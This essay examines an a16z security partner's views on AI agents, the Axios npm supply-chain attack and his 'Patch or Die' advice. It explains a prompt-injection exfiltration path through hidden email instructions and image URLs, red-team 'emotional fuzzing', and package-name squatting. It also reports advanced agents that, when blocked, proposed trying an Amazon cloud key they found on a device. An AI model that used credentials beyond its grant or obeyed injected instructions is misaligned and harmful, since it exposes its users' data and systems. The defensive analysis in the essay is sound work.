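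People outside a16z describe the same problem. According to Security Conversations' *Three Buddy Problem*, safeguards on leading models locked the defenders out of their own investigation. Writing on SANS's *SEC536*, someone who co-wrote a post-mortem on the breach advertised a panel called "The Sandbox Let It Out. The Guardrails Locked Us Out". Both sources draw on the experience of Hugging Face's team, so they aren't fully independent, but neither was promoting Neo. The incident also gives de la Garza a better argument for open models than the Simon–Ehrlich bet does, because a company that runs its own model depends less on what a vendor allows its model to discuss.

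Other claims in the episode are weaker, and a16z's list of chapters doesn't say who made them. One chapter is titled "Signatures are dead, and so is behavioral detection", a claim that suits Warner, whose company sells a newer kind of protection. But Security Conversations reports that the agent set off 17,000 alerts before anyone caught it. Hugging Face's existing tools had evidently detected something, and the failure was in sorting the alerts and acting on them.

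Another chapter describes honeypots, decoys that no honest user should touch, as a source of false alarms, presumably because a harmless agent may touch one while looking for a way to finish its task. Thinkst, which sells such decoys, still advertises "almost no false-positives". According to a third chapter, half of business applications will use agents before 2027. De la Garza's remark that every customer was building something with agents is a much weaker claim, since one experimental chatbot per company would make it true.

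By October, de la Garza and Lackey (2026) were warning in *Patch or Die* that people were finding and exploiting flaws at an unprecedented rate. Two of their colleagues, Ezra and Zhang (2026), argue in *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed* that turning a bug into a working exploit used to take scarce skill and became cheap in 2025 and 2026, while patching got no faster. They give the example of two critical bugs in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, and cite Amazon's security researchers as saying that attempts to exploit them began four days before public disclosure. This supports the warning about speed, but it doesn't show that attackers have gained more from AI than defenders have, and Saxe thinks that so far they haven't.

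De la Garza takes no position in these conversations on AI legislation, breach disclosure rules, alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) or catastrophic risk. He came closest when he told Knight that companies should stop treating security as a competitive advantage, especially for nuclear power plants and aircraft. He didn't propose a rule, though the remark fits his complaint about hidden incidents, and he had expected stricter regulation of software when he was at Box. a16z discusses policy elsewhere, including in *Cyber Resilience in an AI World*, but he isn't one of the speakers there.

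## What does he tell companies to do about AI agents and unpatched software?

De la Garza tells companies to use AI agents but limit what each one can access. In October 2026 he added much harsher advice about software in general, telling companies to stop tolerating known flaws even if that delays new products.

### Why agents need their own security

An AI agent that edits code or answers customers has to log in to other systems, so it needs passwords or access keys, which security people call secrets. De la Garza and Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security focused on this in a16z's *TruffleHog Creator* in November 2025, and also discussed why leaks of secrets are getting worse. Days earlier, Axios (2025) had reported that a16z was co-leading a $25 million investment in Truffle.

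Agents don't seem to make the most familiar version of this mistake, leaving secrets in code, more often than people do. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found passwords or keys in 0.9 percent of the code changes proposed by coding agents and 2.2 percent of those proposed by people. But that comparison doesn't show what an agent does with a key it finds. De la Garza, then acting CISO at a16z, tested this with OpenClaw, an open source personal assistant. In a16z's *OpenClaw* (2026), a conversation from March, he described giving agents tasks they couldn't complete with the tools they had. Some models gave up, but more advanced ones turned to hacking techniques, such as proposing to try an Amazon cloud key they had found on his device.

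Agents can also be misled by what they read. In his and de la Garza's *Why social engineering now works on machines* (December 2025), Ian Webster of Promptfoo explained this with the "lethal trifecta", a term from the programmer Simon Willison. An agent is unsafe if it takes in untrusted text, can see sensitive data and can send information out. For example, an assistant might read incoming email, have access to customer records and be able to display images. A stranger could then send an email with hidden instructions to put a customer's details into the web address of an image. When the assistant loads the image, the details go to the stranger's server. The attack fails if the assistant lacks any one of the three abilities.

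Promptfoo looks for such weaknesses by having its agents conduct up to 30,000 conversations with a customer's agent. They often succeed with ordinary pressure, such as an urgent request while the manager is out. De la Garza called this "emotional fuzzing", after the practice of feeding a program strange inputs until something breaks, and said he was amazed that persuasion could work on a computer.

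He told Webster about a16z's first security incident with generative AI. A software supplier had added an agent that answered questions about a customer's data. The agent refused when someone asked for another firm's data by name, but it returned data from one customer after another when someone asked for "my report". In a16z's *Keycard* (January 2026), he told Keycard's chief executive, Ian Livingston, what appears to be the same story, but about a company he had heard of. He used the story to show Webster the need for testing and Livingston the need for better identity controls.

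Both lessons are fair, but nobody had to trick this agent. The supplier had apparently given it access to every customer's records and relied on it to choose the right ones. If the database had released only a16z's records to a16z, the model's behaviour wouldn't have mattered. De la Garza compared the problem to the early cloud, when companies left services open to anyone. He thought the consequences were worse now, because an intruder once had to search documents for particular terms and can now ask whether the chief executive cheated on their taxes.

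Livingston proposes tying permissions to a task. A partner at an investment firm may be allowed to see the finances of dozens of companies. If the partner asks an agent to compare two of them, the agent should get access only to those two, and only for as long as the comparison takes. Most existing systems grant access based on a person's role and leave it in place. *Investing in Keycard* (Lackey, Li and colleagues, 2025), a post de la Garza co-wrote, makes the same point about systems built for people clicking buttons.

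IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives this some support. Of the organisations IBM studied, 13 percent reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97 percent of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The 97 percent is hard to interpret without the same figure for organisations that had no such breach, because almost all of them may have lacked the controls too.

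De la Garza doesn't think a security chief can respond by banning agents. He told Livingston that the cloud had ended "the empire of no" and made roadkill of the CISOs who resisted it. He expected people to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future, for example by approving an agent's purchases before it makes them. Two of his later guests described how they apply the same approach, according to automated summaries of the talks. In a16z's *Datadog CISO on Securing AI Agents at Scale*, Emilio Escobar said that Datadog gives agents temporary credentials when they need them and uses a language model as a "judge" of whether code is malicious. In a16z's *How Microsoft is Adapting to the AI Era* (2026), the speakers compared agents to interns who lash out when something blocks their goal. Microsoft first wanted to ban OpenClaw, then looked for ways to run it safely, with separate identities,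 containers and close logging.

In the OpenClaw conversation, de la Garza was hopeful for a reason that goes back to his time at Box. People resist two-factor logins and other inconvenient controls, but agents "don't care", so companies could finally use controls that staff would never tolerate. This is a good point, but an agent may still look for a way around a control, as his own experiments showed.

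### The Axios attack

On 31 March 2026 an attacker hijacked Axios, a free component that JavaScript programs use to send requests over the web. Developers download it more than 100 million times a week. De la Garza and colleagues published *Et Tu, Agent?* two days after the attack.

The attacker got into a maintainer's account on npm, the public registry where developers get JavaScript packages. The maintainer had two-factor authentication on and couldn't explain the break-in, according to Datadog Security Labs, but one branch of Axios still relied on a long-lived access token. If the attacker used that token, the attack began with the kind of secret de la Garza had discussed with Ayrey.

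Socket's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026) reconstructs what followed. The attacker had already published a harmless copy of a cryptography library under the name plain-crypto-js. About 18 hours later, the attacker published a malicious version, then two new releases of Axios that listed it as a dependency, which npm fetches automatically. The attacker didn't change Axios's own code. On installation, a script in plain-crypto-js checked the operating system, downloaded a program that gave the attacker remote control, and then replaced itself with a clean file. StepSecurity found that the malware contacted the attacker's server within two seconds.

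A backdoor published minutes ago isn't on the lists of known vulnerabilities that most scanning tools rely on. De la Garza and his co-authors argue that agents make this problem worse because they choose packages, install them and submit the result without anyone checking it. They also describe an attack that exploits package names invented by language models. In one study they cite, nearly 20 percent of the packages that AI recommended didn't exist, and 43 percent of the invented names came up consistently. An attacker can register one of those names, fill the package with malware and wait for it to be installed.

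That danger is real, but the Axios attack isn't an example of it, because a person who ran the same install command got the same malware. The closest link to AI is that Socket found the malware in two packages built on OpenClaw. The packages had probably picked it up automatically while the bad Axios release was the latest version.

The article's main statistic is that agents choose versions with known vulnerabilities 50 percent more often than people do. This roughly matches *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026), which examined 117,062 dependency changes. Agents chose a vulnerable version 2.46 percent of the time and people about 1.6 percent, a difference of roughly nine bad choices in a thousand. More worryingly, fixing the agents' choices required a major upgrade, the kind most likely to break other code, in 36.8 percent of cases, compared with 12.9 percent for people's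 choices.

In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) found that agents added a new dependency in only 1.3 percent of 26,760 proposed changes and specified a version in 75 percent of those cases. Both studies are about routine choices. The 50 percent figure concerns flaws already on the lists, while the article's argument is mainly about malware that isn't on them, so the figure is poor evidence for the article's main concern.

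### Six minutes and 267 days

De la Garza and his co-authors write that Socket, which they identify as an a16z company, detected the malicious dependency within six minutes. They compare this with an industry average of 267 days to detect a supply chain breach and say Socket was about 63,000 times faster.

The six minutes are accurate by Socket's own log. The attacker published the package at 23:59:12 UTC, and Socket flagged it at 00:05:41, about a quarter of an hour before the first bad Axios release. The 267 days come from IBM's 2025 research. Infosecurity Magazine's *Data Breach Costs Fall for First Time in Five Years* gives that figure as the average time to resolve a breach that came through a supplier, and SpyCloud describes it as the time to detect and contain one. Dividing 267 days by six minutes is meaningless, because the first figure includes the time a company takes to deal with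 an intruder, while the second is only the time a scanner took to mark a file as suspicious.

It is fairer to compare Socket with another scanner. Sonatype's *Axios Compromise on npm Introduces Hidden Malicious Package* says the company flagged the packages at 01:04 UTC, about 58 minutes after Socket. Socket deserves credit for that lead, which is valuable when malware acts in seconds, but it is far shorter than 267 days.

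The attack continued after it was detected. The poisoned versions stayed available for about 3 hours and 19 minutes, according to OpenSourceMalware, until an npm administrator removed them. Socket's warning protected only those who had a tool that acted on it. The article doesn't mention that there was also a free defence. Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack* notes that projects were safe if they kept a lockfile, a record of the exact version of every package, and used npm's command for installing only those versions.

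### "Patch or Die"

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, 2026). PHP runs roughly 70 percent of websites. Zhang and Colby say in *The New Security Agenda* (2026) that the flaws had existed for more than a decade before researchers working with an OpenAI programme helped find them.

The next day, de la Garza and Lackey sent a message to a16z's portfolio companies, which they published on 23 October. They wrote that "every AI agent is an insider threat", meaning that it already has legitimate access and could misuse it, while companies have built their defences against outsiders. They suggested that company leaders consider five "drastic changes":

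1. Spend much more on security. The average large company gives it about 10 percent of its technology budget, and they suggest doubling that.
2. Adopt "zero tolerance" for new features and releases, and consider delaying them until all vulnerabilities are patched.
3. Switch off neglected systems, such as old labs and test environments. "If it isn't tied to revenue, kill it."
4. End risk acceptance, the formal process by which a company decides to leave a known problem unfixed.
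5. Scale up agents instead of people, and automate as much detection and response as possible.

For a company with a $100 million technology budget, doubling security spending means going from $10 million to $20 million. If the total stays the same, everything else has to shrink from $90 million to $80 million, a cut of about 11 percent. De la Garza and Lackey don't say where the money should come from or why spending should double. Zhang and Colby surveyed 100 CISOs for a16z, and 87 percent expected to spend more on security in 2027, which supports an increase but not doubling in particular.

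a16z invests in security companies, so it benefits when other companies buy more security. But it also owns part of the companies it was writing to, and loses money if they ship late. So its advice to delay releases is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch than its advice to spend more on security.

Switching off neglected systems is the best of the five. It costs little, removes flaws without anyone having to patch them, and can usually be reversed. The revenue test is too crude, though, since backups earn nothing until a company needs them. It can also miss dangerous systems that earn money, such as supermarket refrigeration. Ezra and Zhang describe attackers warming the refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets in one night that October, mostly through old controllers that no longer receive fixes.

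### Is it worth fixing everything?

Many flaws can wait. Ezra and Zhang cite research by the security company Dragos in which only 2 percent of industrial vulnerabilities needed immediate action. At that rate, a company with 5,000 flaws would have 100 urgent ones.

But nobody knows in advance which 100 they are, and AI is making the usual guesses less reliable. Ezra and Zhang describe a Linux kernel bug that Red Hat had rated as moderate because an attacker would have to win a race against the computer's own timing. An unreleased Anthropic model won that race in under an hour. A company that had accepted the risk because the attack seemed too difficult would have been wrong. And if urgent flaws stay at 2 percent of the total while the total doubles, their number doubles too.

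This is a strong case for fixing more flaws and distrusting old ratings, but not for treating all flaws alike. Ezra and Zhang also cite a Verizon report in which companies had fully fixed only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using. Those should come first, which a zero tolerance policy doesn't require. Escobar of Datadog worried that companies will treat a flaw as critical merely because an AI found it.

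De la Garza and Lackey are more convincing about how companies abuse risk acceptance. A manager signs a form to leave an old server alone for six months, then keeps renewing it, and after ten years nobody remembers why. A company could stop this by making each acceptance expire after a fixed period, with no renewals. It would still need a way to accept some risks, because some flaws have no fix. Ezra and Zhang cite a finding that about a quarter of 2025's security advisories for industrial equipment came with no patch or other remedy.

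### The danger of patching too fast

Patches can also do damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Ezra and Zhang cite this example and warn that a company deploying patches hundreds or thousands of times a day would only replace attacks with downtime it caused itself.

Lackey (2026) gives the best answer to this objection in *The Dream of the 1990s Is Alive Again in Cybersecurity*. He writes that companies held back updates because the risk of breaking something was greater than the risk of waiting, and he expects that balance to change now that AI has made attacks so fast. This is plausible, and he admits that patching everything is harder than it sounds. But the balance will differ between a web server that a company can restore in minutes and a hospital's infusion pump.

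The malware in the Axios attack arrived as an update, so a company that installed every new version at once was in more danger that night than one that waited a day. The advice in "Patch or Die" can therefore conflict with the lesson of "Et Tu, Agent?", a problem de la Garza and Lackey don't address. A company can follow both by rushing urgent security fixes and holding routine updates for inspection, but neither piece recommends this.

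Two weeks after "Patch or Die", Ezra and Zhang argued in the same a16z newsletter that the gap between exploit and patch "won't close by patching harder". Someone has to find the affected systems, test the fix, schedule it and check the result, and Verizon put the median time for a full repair at 43 days. *The Day After the Zero-Days*, which comes from outside a16z, similarly argues that spending on AI now speeds up finding flaws but not installing fixes. Ezra and Zhang would rather protect machines that stay unpatched. During the PHP emergency, hosting and content-delivery companies blocked attacks before they reached vulnerable servers, although between 2.6 and 4.4 million installations lacked this protection.

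The disagreement is partly about audience. Ezra and Zhang's hardest cases are power grids, medical devices and vehicles. De la Garza and Lackey were writing to companies backed by a venture capital firm, many of which run modern software that they can update in an afternoon. "Patch faster" is reasonable advice for those companies, but it is much weaker as a rule for "every company leader", the audience named in the published subtitle.

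### Hiring more insiders

Companies hire employees even though employees are insider threats. This is the best defence of recommending more agents, which otherwise seems odd if every agent is an insider threat too. Companies can manage the risk from agents as they do with employees, through limited access, supervision and records. OpenAI already works this way, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec, which summarises Greg Brockman's account of using agents to sort alerts and respond to attacks on the company's own systems.

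Yet none of the five measures limits what an agent may do. The message leaves out temporary credentials, separate identities, permissions for a single task and human approval, all of which came up in de la Garza's own conversations. This is its most serious omission, because a security agent can easily have the whole lethal trifecta. Such an agent reads logs and emails that attackers may have written, can see sensitive systems, and often needs to communicate externally.

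Agents that install the patches need checking as well. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous (2026) found that, overall, coding agents broke compatibility with existing software in 3.45 percent of their changes, less often than people did. But the rate rose to 6.72 percent for reorganising code and 9.35 percent for routine chores. Patching is closer to those tasks than to writing new features. Security chiefs don't seem ready to replace their staff. In Zhang and Colby's survey, nearly half expected to add people in 2027, and only 4 percent expected to cut.

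This advice differs sharply from what de la Garza said in 2017, when his daily worry was meeting strict security requirements without destroying innovation. In 2026 he called for "zero tolerance" of unfixed flaws, a phrase he had applied to bad user experience at Box. He would presumably defend the change by saying that a late product is better than a break-in, and that in 2017 a company usually had weeks before anyone could exploit a new flaw. But his old argument that annoying controls send people to unapproved tools still applies, and Microsoft quotes one of its deputy CISOs, Yonatan Zunger, making much the same argument about AI agents. A developer whose release has been on hold for a month could easily turn to a coding agent on a personal laptop.
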